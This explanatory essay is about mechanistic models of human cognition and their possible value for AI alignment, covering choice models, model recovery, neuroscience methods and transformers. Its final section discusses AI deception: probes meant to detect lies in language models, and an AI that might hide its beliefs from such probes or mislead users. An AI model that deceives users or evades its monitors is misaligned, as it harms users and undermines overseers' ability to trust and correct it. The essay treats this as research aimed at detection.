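# How Mechanistic Models of Human Cognition Could Inform AI Alignment

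## What is a mechanistic model of human cognition?

A mechanistic model of human cognition is an account of the parts and operations in a person's mind or brain that produce a behaviour, such as recognising a face or choosing between two jobs. Researchers judge a predictive model, by contrast, only by how well it forecasts what people do, regardless of how it works inside. Psychologists and neuroscientists have been building mechanistic models since the mid-twentieth century to understand people. Some researchers now also want to use them to help make artificial intelligence safe.

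The problem they have in mind is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want or value. Nobody can write down in full what people want, so developers use human judgments as a substitute. A developer first trains a language model only to predict text. The result is called a base model, and the further training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training. In one standard form of post-training, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly. (Developers also use AI graders that work from written principles, and tasks such as coding where a program can check the result.) The scoring network serves as a reward function, a rule that assigns outcomes or actions a number that a learner is trained to make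 large.

This procedure relies on an assumption about human thinking. A click on the left-hand answer is evidence that the rater prefers it, but it can also be a slip, a habit or a misreading. To turn clicks into scores, the developer needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their observed choices, including their errors. The usual model assumes that people pick the better answer more reliably when it is better by a wider margin, and that their mistakes are otherwise random. If raters in fact lean towards longer answers, or towards answers that agree with their own opinions, their errors are not random. The scoring network will then learn to score such answers higher, as if the errors were real preferences, and the assistant will learn to produce them.

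Cognitive scientists usually use "alignment" to mean that a model's responses match those of people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* and add a footnote to distinguish it from the AI safety sense. "Human-likeness" is a less ambiguous term for this match. A very human-like system could be badly aligned in the AI safety sense, since people deceive and bully one another.

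### What, how, and in what hardware

The question "How does the mind do it?" can mean several things, which are usually separated using the levels of description proposed by David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) proposed four levels, and *Vision* (Marr, 1982) settled on three. The computational level describes what a system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents information and the steps that lead from input to output. The implementation level describes the hardware that carries out those steps, whether neurons or silicon.

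A computational-level description of adding 27 and 38 gives only the sum, 65, which can be reached by different procedures. One child adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens. A younger child counts up from 27 one number at a time, and a calculator works in binary. All three get 65, so you can't tell from their correct answers who used which procedure. You might be able to tell from timing, because the child who counts needs 38 steps for this sum but only three for 27 + 3, while the child who works in columns does about the same amount of work for both. Mistakes might also help, because forgetting to carry gives 55, while losing count gives something like 64 or 66.

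Marr insisted on the computational level because neuroscientists tended to skip it. "You cannot understand stereopsis simply by thinking about neurons," Marr wrote of the ability to see depth by combining the views from two eyes. The brain has to match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's, and many pairings are possible. It can solve this problem only with assumptions about the world, for instance that each point has only one match and that depth mostly changes smoothly across a surface. A recording from a neuron does not provide those assumptions, though they may help explain the recording.

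The same levels explain why human-like behavior is weak evidence about mechanism. Shah and colleagues point out that a language model might solve the same task as people but use different representations or search strategies. It would then match people at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A mechanistic model of cognition must specify at least the algorithmic level. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it must also describe neurons.

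### Sketches, possible mechanisms and actual ones

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Most accounts of mechanisms start from this definition. The paper's main example is the channel that admits sodium into a nerve cell. A voltage change spreading along the cell's membrane repels the positive charges on a coiled stretch of the channel protein. The coil turns and a pore opens. Sodium ions move in, and the voltage inside the cell rises. Each step causes the next, and an explanation that omits a step has a gap there.

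Scientists rarely arrive at such an account in one go, and the same paper illustrates this with the discovery of how cells make proteins. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the assembly took place, but it had no step that could put the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in the right order. An account with a known gap like this is a mechanism sketch. In 1954 James Watson filled the gap by proposing that the molecule RNA has holes of different shapes, into which different amino acids fit. Given the evidence of the time, this was a possible and even plausible mechanism, since its parts could do the job, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA sits in the ribosomes, where proteins are assembled, and biologists found that this RNA is very similar in species whose DNA differs greatly, so it could hardly contain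 the differently shaped holes that different proteins would need. The actual mechanism depends on parts missing from both diagrams: messenger RNA, which carries a copy of the gene's sequence, and transfer RNAs, which bring the amino acids and pair with the messenger by weak chemical bonds.

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf (2011) notes in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that mechanistic models vary on two separate scales. One runs from a sketch to a complete model, depending on how much of the system the model covers and how correctly. The other runs from a possible to an actual mechanism, depending on the evidence. A detailed model can therefore still be a guess, and a coarse one can be well confirmed.

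Psychology has always had plenty of sketches of mechanisms. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver warns in particular about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent". These terms are harmless as placeholders, but when people forget that nobody has yet said what the encoding consists of, they mistake a labelled box in a diagram for an explanation.

### Must the parts be parts of the brain?

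Machamer and colleagues took their cases from molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether cognition fits the same pattern. Craver takes a firmer position, starting from the observation that a model can predict very well without explaining anything. Ptolemy's epicycles give the positions of the planets without explaining why planets move. A Tinkertoy machine that plays tic-tac-toe doesn't explain how people play, and a slide rule multiplies numbers in a way that most people don't. Even Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the electrical impulse in a nerve cell fell short of an explanation, as Hodgkin and Huxley themselves said.

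Craver thinks the difference matters in practice because someone who knows a mechanism can predict when a regularity will break down. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli gave seven chimpanzees a clear tube with a peanut inside and a trap in its floor. Three learned to push the peanut out by inserting a stick at the end farther from it. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which disabled the trap, they kept pushing from the far end. The habit did no harm, but it suggests that they had learned a rule of thumb and not how the trap worked. A scoring network trained on raters' clicks may likewise keep applying a rule of thumb after the questions or the raters change.

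Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly map onto components and activities of the mechanism behind it, and the dependencies between those variables map onto causal relations between the components. On their account, an equation that fits the data without such a mapping only redescribes the data. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, reads them as claiming that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic, and reports strong resistance from people who work with mathematical models of neural systems.

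Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, extend the argument to psychology. Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities, a method called functional analysis. A child can do long division, for example, because the child can multiply, subtract and copy digits in a certain order. Piccinini and Craver regard this kind of explanation as a mechanism sketch, which omits the structures that carry out the steps and becomes a full mechanistic explanation when someone fills them in. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short note on the paper, Piccinini concludes that psychology has no separate kind of explanation and describes aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscience describes.

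Weiskopf disagrees, drawing on models that psychologists actually use. One, by John Hummel and Irving Biederman, describes how people recognise objects. It extracts edges from a line drawing, then corners and axes of symmetry, then simple solids such as blocks and cones with their relative positions, and finally names the object. Like people, it copes well when the picture is enlarged, shifted or mirrored, and less well when it is rotated. But to keep track of which features belong together, it uses links that carry signals at infinite speed, and Hummel and Biederman knew that no brain contains such links. The brain also need not have a separate patch of visual cortex for each of the model's stages. Weiskopf thinks the model still explains object recognition, because something in the brain does the job that the links stand for, and because the order of the model's stages corresponds to an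 order of causes in the person.

This could let in any model that happens to fit the data, so Weiskopf requires separate evidence for each ability a model posits. If we explain a child's division as a combination of multiplication and copying, we need separate evidence that the child can multiply and copy. This requirement constrains models, though less tightly than requiring them to map onto brain tissue would.

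Saul Sternberg's memory experiment, which Rumana (2025) discusses in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, shows that behaviour alone can give a reason to prefer one account of a mental procedure to another. Sternberg gave people a short list of digits and, after a pause, asked whether a test digit had been on it. If they searched the list one digit at a time and stopped at a match, a "yes" after a list of five would take three comparisons on average and a "no" would take five, so "yes" should come sooner. It did not, and Sternberg concluded that people run through the whole list before answering, even after passing the match. His conclusion describes a procedure without mentioning neurons. Rumana defends Piccinini and Craver's argument when the aim is to explain everything that went into one particular response, but grants that it fails for explanations of general types of behaviour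 and for questions like Sternberg's, which ask why people took this long and not longer.

Others go further than Weiskopf. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, argues that psychological explanations can have force even when nothing is known about the neural details. Egan holds that it can be explanatory to state which mathematical function a system computes and why computing it amounts to the ability being explained. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this area "highly disputed territory". But the dispute matters less than it seems for predicting what people will choose and where they will go wrong. Craver and Weiskopf both want evidence that a model's parts are real in some sense. A mapping onto the brain is one strong way to get that evidence, but requiring one would be a mistake. Both also rate a model more highly the more questions it can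 be used to answer about what would happen if things were different.

### Two products and four experts

A simple task from the psychology of decision making illustrates what a procedure is. A person has to choose between two products, A and B. Four experts have rated each product favourably (1) or unfavourably (0), and the person knows that the experts are right 90, 80, 70 and 60% of the time, respectively. Here are three ways to choose.

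With take-the-best, a person starts with the most reliable expert. If that expert rates the products differently, the person picks the favoured one and stops, and otherwise moves on to the next most reliable expert. With tallying, the person ignores reliability and counts each product's favourable ratings. With weighted addition, the person gives each expert a weight, adds up the weights of the experts who favour each product, and compares the totals. A natural weight is reliability minus 0.5, since an expert who is right half the time is no better than chance. The weights are then 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

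| Procedure | A = (1,0,0,1), B = (0,1,1,1) | A = (1,0,0,0), B = (0,0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A, on the first expert's word | A, on the first expert's word |
| Tallying | B, by 3 to 2 | B, by 2 to 1 |
| Weighted addition | B, by 0.6 to 0.5 | A, by 0.4 to 0.3 |

Together, the two pairs distinguish the three procedures, but such pairs are unusual. Four ratings allow 16 different products, which form 120 pairs. All three procedures lead to the same choice on 84 of these pairs. Tallying ends in a draw on another 27, and two of the procedures favor opposite products on only 9. Take-the-best and weighted addition agree on 112 of the 120 pairs, weighted addition ends in a draw on five, and the two contradict each other on three. In each of those three, the best expert favors one product and the second and third experts favor the other. An experimenter who picked pairs at random could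 therefore find that weighted addition predicted about 93% of the choices of someone who was actually using take-the-best.

Take-the-best and weighted addition are nonetheless different mechanisms, because different things happen in the person's head. Take-the-best needs a ranking of the experts and a rule for stopping, but no arithmetic, while weighted addition needs four numbers and every rating. If the first expert's record falls from 90% to 75%, the two procedures no longer agree on the second pair in the table. Someone using take-the-best now starts with the 80% expert, who rated both products unfavourably, then moves on to the 75% expert and still picks A. Under weighted addition, A's total falls to 0.25 against 0.3 for B, so the choice switches to B.

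Researchers can also interfere with the procedure itself. If a distraction made people forget which expert was which while they could still see all the ratings, those who tally could carry on as before, but those using take-the-best would not know whose rating to check first. If people had to uncover the ratings one expert at a time, those using take-the-best would often stop after the first. A model that predicts only choices makes no such predictions. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) criticise Centaur, a language model trained on the responses of some 60,000 people in psychology experiments, for predicting behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition.

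A workable standard for a mechanistic model of cognition is that it must specify its parts and the procedure that connects them. It must also predict what people will do in new conditions, on data not used to fit it, and what changes when someone alters one of the parts. In one hypothetical model of the raters who train an AI assistant, raters first compare how confident two answers sound and check the facts only if the answers sound equally confident. The parts are the two cues and their order. The model predicts that raters will judge accuracy much better when both answers have the same tone, and that telling them to check the facts first will reverse many of their choices. A behavioral experiment could show either prediction to be false within a week, without measuring brain activity.

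## How can one tell whether a model has the mechanism right?

An experiment can refute the model in which raters compare tone before they check facts, but it can't prove it, because a different procedure might lead to the same choices. Some tests can rule out more of these rival models than others. The weakest test is whether the model fits data the researcher already has. In the strongest, the researcher predicts what will happen if part of the mechanism is changed, and then changes it.

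### Scoring a model's predictions

People don't choose the same way every time, so most models of choice predict a probability for each option. The usual score for such a model is the negative log-likelihood. For each choice, the researcher takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked, and drops the minus sign. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 scores 3.00. The researcher adds up or averages these scores, and lower is better.

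Suppose the person choosing between two products rated by four experts picks A, A and B from three pairs. Take-the-best favours A every time, and the researcher assumes that people mistakenly pick the other product in 5% of their choices. Weighted addition favours B, A and B, each by a margin of 0.1, which the researcher assumes gives the favoured product a 60% chance of being picked.

| Pair | Person picks | Take-the-best: probability and score | Weighted addition: probability and score |
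|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1,0,0,1), B = (0,1,1,1) | A | 0.95, scores 0.05 | 0.40, scores 0.92 |
| A = (1,0,0,0), B = (0,0,1,1) | A | 0.95, scores 0.05 | 0.60, scores 0.51 |
| A = (1,0,0,0), B = (0,1,1,0) | B | 0.05, scores 3.00 | 0.60, scores 0.51 |
| Total | | 3.10 | 1.94 |

Both models predict correctly two times out of three, but take-the-best scores much worse because it gave the person's choice a very low probability the one time it was wrong. Tossing a coin would have scored 2.08. The poor score comes from the assumed slip rate, not the procedure. If the researcher raises the slip rate to one in three, the total for take-the-best falls to 1.91, and weighted addition gets the same total if its favoured product has a two-thirds chance. The score therefore depends on both the procedure and the assumption about errors, and these three choices can't show which procedure the person used.

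Fitting means adjusting the slip rate until the score is as good as possible, and a model with more adjustable numbers can fit more. The Akaike information criterion penalizes those extra numbers by adding twice the count of fitted numbers to twice the total negative log-likelihood. Lower is again better. If the researcher lets all four expert weights vary, weighted addition can get its total down to 1.39. Its criterion is then 2 × 4 + 2 × 1.39, or 10.8, while take-the-best, with only the slip rate fitted, gets 2 × 1 + 2 × 1.91, or 5.8. Three choices are far too few for real use, but the arithmetic is the same for three thousand. The criterion helps guard against needless complexity, but it doesn't show whether every model in the comparison is wrong.

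No choice of weights gets the total below 1.39. The first and third pairs differ only in the fourth expert's ratings, which are the same for both products within each pair, yet the person picked A once and B once. A model that ignores such an expert must give A the same probability both times. The best it can do is 50%, so these two pairs alone add at least 1.39 to the total.

The noise ceiling is the limit that people's inconsistency sets on how well any model can predict them. Researchers estimate it by asking the same question twice or, in brain studies, by presenting the same picture or sound again. Suppose that every question has two options and someone picks their usual favourite 90% of the time. Their answers to repeated questions will agree 82% of the time, and even a perfect model will predict only 90% of their choices, with an average negative log-likelihood of about 0.33. A model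 that gets 85% right is therefore only five percentage points below the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on what information the model gets, since someone's earlier answers may explain part of what looked like noise. Models with quite different mechanisms can reach the same ceiling, so reaching it doesn't show that a model has the mechanism right.

### New people and new tasks

A more direct guard against overfitting is to fit the model to some people and test it on others. A model that has only learned the quirks of the first group will fail this test, but a model with the wrong mechanism can still pass if it predicts well for everyone in the experiment. For example, if both groups used take-the-best, weighted addition would predict the second group's choices about as well as the first's.

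Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the same thing can happen on a very large scale. They simulated millions of solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had not been trained on.

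Vafa and colleagues then gave the network a new task that depends on the same mechanism, predicting the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. After a little further training on 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best reproduced its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and one made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and not on distance at all. When the search was applied to a comparison model that received the masses and distances directly, it found the correct law every time. That model's task was easier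 than the transformer's, which required working from positions, but its success shows that the formula search was sound.

A model can predict well without having the real mechanism. For example, networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello gave a legal move as their top suggestion about 90% of the time or more. When Vafa and colleagues further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict legal next moves.

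The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2026) compares the orbit network to Ptolemy's epicycles in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, published in The Transmitter. He notes that predictions of the planets' positions barely improved when Newton's theory replaced the old one, but Newton's single law also covered falling apples and the tides. Zador expects the same problem in neuroscience, where a network might predict the firing of motor cortex cells very well without anyone learning what the cells compute.

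This failure can be avoided. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) repeated a simplified version of the experiment. They gave the network exact coordinates instead of sorting positions into 7,000 bins, as Vafa and colleagues had. They also added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. Then they varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100, they could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, and the force less well. With only two, which is all that Newton's laws require, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

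But the network with 100 positions predicted orbits better. Anyone who chose between the two by their predictions would have picked the one that fits curves over the one that computes forces. However, as Vafa and colleagues caution about this kind of reading in general, finding a quantity in a network's activity does not show that the network uses it.

If a model of people also predicts their behavior on a new task, its predictions don't just reflect rules of thumb tied to the old one. But the new task has to depend on the same mechanism. A model of how people choose between products may fail to predict how they choose friends because that choice depends on a different mechanism.

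### Letting the model act, and checking the test itself

A model can forecast a person's choices accurately mostly because it is given that person's earlier choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which people choose repeatedly between two options. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds switch without warning. Suppose a player stays with the first option for 55 rounds and then moves to the second for good. A model that always predicts the player's previous choice will be wrong only once, even though it ignores rewards. If that model plays the game by itself, it mostly repeats its first choice and never adapts to the switch.

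A generative test lets a model play by itself, which rules out models that only work when they are given a real person's previous choices. Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, did well at forecasting in this game but often adapted poorly when it played alone. Passing a generative test doesn't show that a model has the mechanism right. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can produce realistic behaviour while its workings remain opaque, just as the program AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold.

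Researchers also need to know whether their method can tell the candidate mechanisms apart. They can test this by simulating people whose mechanism they know. A common model of the game above keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. After each round, it moves the estimate towards the reward by a fraction called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward of 1. A second number, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the model picks the option with the higher estimate. If it is 3, the model picks an option estimated at 0.6 over one at 0.5 about 57% of the time. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* recommends simulating a player with these two values and fitting the model to its choices. If the method works, the fitted values should be close to 0.2 and 3.

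The same check works for whole models. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* simulated 200 datasets and found a correlation of 0.948 between the true and fitted learning rates in its best model. Each candidate model also explained the data it had generated better than the other candidates did. The check exposed a weakness in *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test*, a study of how people work out a hidden rule for sorting cards. The fitting was generally accurate, but it tended to underestimate sensitivity to reward and punishment in players whose sensitivity was moderate or high.

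Recovery of this kind shows that a method would find the right model if that model were among the candidates, but people may be using a procedure that none of the candidates describes.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Neuroscientists often start with no list of candidate mechanisms and hope to discover the right one from recordings. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether the field's standard methods could do this for a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if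 they were three behaviours of an animal.

They knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts that carry it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic unit adds the contents of two small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit consists of adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

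Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each mattered for only one or two games. A researcher who found such a pattern in a brain might conclude that it had an area dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out small operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails if it needs the disabled operation.

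They then drew tuning curves, which in neuroscience show how a cell's activity varies with some feature of what an animal sees. They treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted the activity of transistors against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the examples they show has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

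The wiring diagram was essential for building the simulation, but analysing it did not explain how the chip works. An algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their connections. Some types matched real roles, such as holding a stored value, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. Another method, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. But it missed the influence in the opposite direction during *Pitfall*, and it wrongly inferred communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

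Other analyses gave results that closely resembled brain data. The average activity of groups of transistors showed rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched real features of the chip, such as its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But the methods did not get from "this part matters" to "this part adds two numbers", and no result pointed to the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

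The study divided neuroscientists. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have backup circuits that can take over when others fail. They also rewire themselves as they learn and behave variably, whereas a chip runs any program on fixed hardware and gives the same response every time. Some people who heard Jonas present the work thought it attacked a straw man. But Zador said it put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed, and Christof Koch of the Allen Institute welcomed its "message of humility".

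The differences Sejnowski points out are real, but most of them make the chip easier to analyse than a brain. It has one type of component and no randomness, and Jonas and Kording could record and disable every part. A better objection is that they used the methods without a hypothesis, and on behaviour that mixed many operations. They accept much of this. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single calculation, and they say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test once someone had proposed it. Their results therefore count against the hope that a mechanism will emerge from enough data, but much less against experiments that test a specific proposal.

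### Changing a part and predicting the effect

An intervention can separate models that make identical predictions, because the models imply different results when a particular part changes. In people, researchers can study accidental brain damage, stimulate an area of the brain, or alter the task to interfere with one step of a procedure. The change has to be small. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) requires minimal interventions because someone could otherwise swap the whole system for another with the desired behaviour and learn nothing about the original's structure.

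Even a precise intervention can mislead when researchers make only one at a time. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used a network of 19 units that had evolved to play *Space Invaders* and averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing one unit together with all 11 of its connections did no harm, which would normally suggest that the unit was unimportant. But cutting only the unit's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

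The wiring explains the paradox. The unit represents "do nothing", and the loop suppresses it when another unit keeps activating it. Without the loop, the player chooses "do nothing" too often and stays still in front of the aliens' lasers. Without the whole unit, the player can't choose to do nothing, so the loop isn't needed. Cutting both the loop and the input from the other unit also restores the score. Neuroscientists have seen similar effects in cats and people, in whom a second lesion can partly reverse the impairment caused by a first.

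Fakhar and Hilgetag dealt with this by disabling many combinations of parts and averaging how much each part added to the score. This ranked the unit and its loop as the most important parts of the network but didn't show what they did. To find that out, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the units' activity and develop an explanation involving competing actions, which the double cut then supported. A brain would have far too many combinations to test without a hypothesis about which ones to try.

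### When the candidate is a language model

Foundation models, such as language models, are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Researchers increasingly propose them as models of human cognition. Comparing them with people poses an extra difficulty, because a language model produces words and probabilities, while psychologists measure things like reaction times. Shah and colleagues set out four stages for such comparisons. The first is to adapt the human task to the model. In their example, other researchers had turned Raven's matrices, a test in which people find the missing figure in a grid, into grids of digits. The adapted version has to keep the features that make the test informative, such as the wrong answer choices and the gradual increase in difficulty.

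The second stage is a linking hypothesis, which states what in the model corresponds to what in people. A researcher might compare the model's answers with human answers, use each word's improbability under the model (its negative log-likelihood) to stand for how long people take to read it, or use the length of the model's written reasoning to stand for mental effort. These links are open to doubt because answers can change with the wording of the question, larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better, and written reasoning can misrepresent what led to an answer. Whether a model looks human may therefore depend on which link the researcher chooses.

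In the third stage, researchers compare the model with people, paying most attention to the conditions where theories predict different results, because a model can match people well on average and still fail on those conditions. In the fourth stage, they compare different models, or versions of one model with a component removed or the training changed, to find out which features the match depends on. Shah and colleagues hold that a match in a single model shows at most that such a match is possible. The orbit experiments support this view.

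Mariya Toneva, who studies language models and the brain, makes a similar case about brain scores, which summarise how well activity inside an AI model predicts recorded brain activity. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes a puzzling result in which models trained only on text predicted activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. Toneva's team suspected that word length explained this, because words with more letters usually have more sounds. When they located and disrupted the information about word length inside a model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

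Toneva therefore wants neuroscientists to treat these models like mice or fruit flies, as systems they did not design and must experiment on before drawing conclusions. The word-length experiment is good evidence about why the model's score was high, which the score alone could not provide. But it was an intervention on the model, not on anyone's brain. Toneva's team also knew what to look for only because neuroscientists already understood the auditory cortex fairly well, and they lack that understanding for much of the brain.

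## Does alignment need a mechanistic model of the human mind?

Toneva's team could test its explanation because neuroscientists already knew roughly what the auditory cortex does. They know much less about how people believe, deceive or value things, which are the abilities alignment researchers care about most. How much this gap matters depends on which of four claims is being considered. One is that mechanistic models of the mind are necessary for aligning a powerful AI. Another is that they are sufficient, so that anyone who had one could align an AI with little further work. A third is only that they would help, and a fourth is that researchers could obtain them before AI becomes powerful enough for a failure of alignment to be catastrophic.

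People in this debate often defend one of these claims with an argument for another. Brain research could make AI safer without being necessary for safety. If the models are necessary but decades away, the natural conclusion is that developers should stop and wait, which is a very different proposal from increasing neuroscience funding.

### Finding lies inside a machine

A lie detector for a language model has to determine what the model believes, because lying means saying something the speaker believes is false. A developer can't settle this from the model's answers, because those answers might be lies.

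In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that seems to help, called contrast-consistent search. It turns a statement such as "cats are mammals" into a pair, with one version that asserts it and one that denies it. A simple classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity on each version and estimates the probability that the version is true. Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. It learns by making this quantity small, where p and q are its two probabilities:

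(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to nearly 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. The two terms sum to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for an undecided 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for a contradictory 0.9 and 0.9. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers, and it stayed accurate even when those answers were false.

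But a probe can get a low score by tracking anything that flips between a statement and its denial, such as whether a typical writer would agree with the statement. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in the Human Brain* argues that nobody can yet say whether such a probe has found a belief, because cognitive science has no definition of belief precise enough to apply to a machine. It proposes trying the method on people, who can report what they believe and lie on request. Researchers would scan volunteers with a very strong MRI scanner as they read true and false statements, and check whether a probe recovers what the volunteers say they believe. Then they would ask the volunteers to lie. If the signal disappeared, or if people could hide it by thinking of something else, developers would have reason to distrust similar probes in an AI that had a motive to hide its beliefs.

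The post credits much of its reasoning to Milan Cvitkovic, who argued for brain research in *Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment*. One of Cvitkovic's reasons, as Joseph Emerson restates it, is that to find out whether a model performs some human mental operation, researchers must first define the operation, and the best way to check the definition is to test it in humans. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* makes the closely related point that before searching a network for deception, researchers need to know how a description like "it is trying to mislead us" relates to a description of the steps the network carries out.

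Emerson is sympathetic but doubts that the definitions have to be based on humans. One published definition of deception is "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for some purpose other than the truth. A developer could look for whatever inside a model produces this behaviour and change it, without deciding whether the model has beliefs. Suppose a model gives a false answer because the prompt led it to play a character who gets such questions wrong. The model may not be contradicting any belief of its own, so a detector based on human lying could miss the case, even though the user is misled. Emerson isn't sure how convincing this argument is, but doesn't see why human-based definitions would be essential if the goal is only to avoid the behaviour.

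The objection does not avoid psychology completely, because the false beliefs in that definition belong to the person being deceived, though a questionnaire is usually enough to measure them, without a model of the brain. A harder problem is that an AI may make claims that no human can check, and then nobody would notice the false belief. Looking inside the AI would be valuable in that case, and a probe that had already failed on people would be a poor choice. But developers can also test probes on AI models that they have deliberately trained to deceive. The argument therefore suggests that testing probes on people is helpful, but does not show that it is necessary.

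### The brain as a working example

*Neuroscience and Alignment* begins by comparing three strategies: giving an AI good values, making it willing to accept correction, and keeping it under control whatever it wants. It recommends working on values because the human brain is an existing example of a system with human values, and scientists can study it by experiment without first settling hard philosophical questions.

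By the post author's reasoning, neuroscience is essential to alignment whether or not the brain has a distinct mechanism that generates values. The author hopes that it has a fairly clean one, so that researchers could understand that part and ignore the rest. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has a theory of where such a mechanism might lie. If human morality instead draws on every computation in the brain, the author is more pessimistic about every other method too. An AI that had only been through ordinary post-training would do less than a whole brain does, so it would lack something that morality requires, and only a digital copy of a brain would be aligned.

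The pessimistic half of this reasoning is wrong. A calculator adds 27 and 38 correctly while leaving out nearly everything that happens in a child's head, and an AI might likewise reach people's moral judgments by a different route. Researchers would have to test whether it does, because the number of computations in a brain doesn't settle the question. The optimistic half is right that decoding values would help if they have a clean mechanism, but there may be other ways to teach them.

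One commenter on the post preferred to find the structures inside an AI that work like values and steer them with human preferences. The commenter thought that requiring the method to work on brains as well would make the problem harder than it needs to be. The author replied that steering works only when alignment is fairly easy. If the AI's values are nothing like ours, adjusting them won't produce human values, and developers would have to change how they train the AI. A map of the brain wouldn't remove this limit, because it concerns what is inside the AI.

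It also matters whose brain is the example. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether current human preferences are the right target, given that some people are sociopaths or sadists. Ordinary people have moral blind spots too. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* imagines the correct morality as a list of 100 yes-or-no answers, where each person has a 10% chance of getting any given answer wrong. The average person gets 90 right, and the chance that a given person gets all 100 right is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If people's mistakes are independent, though, a majority vote of 11 people has about a 97% chance of getting all 100 right.

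On this view, a system that learns from many people's moral reasoning could do better than a perfect copy of one brain. The calculation depends heavily on people's errors being independent, because voting can't correct a mistake that most people share. But it weakens the idea that we should look for human values in a single brain.

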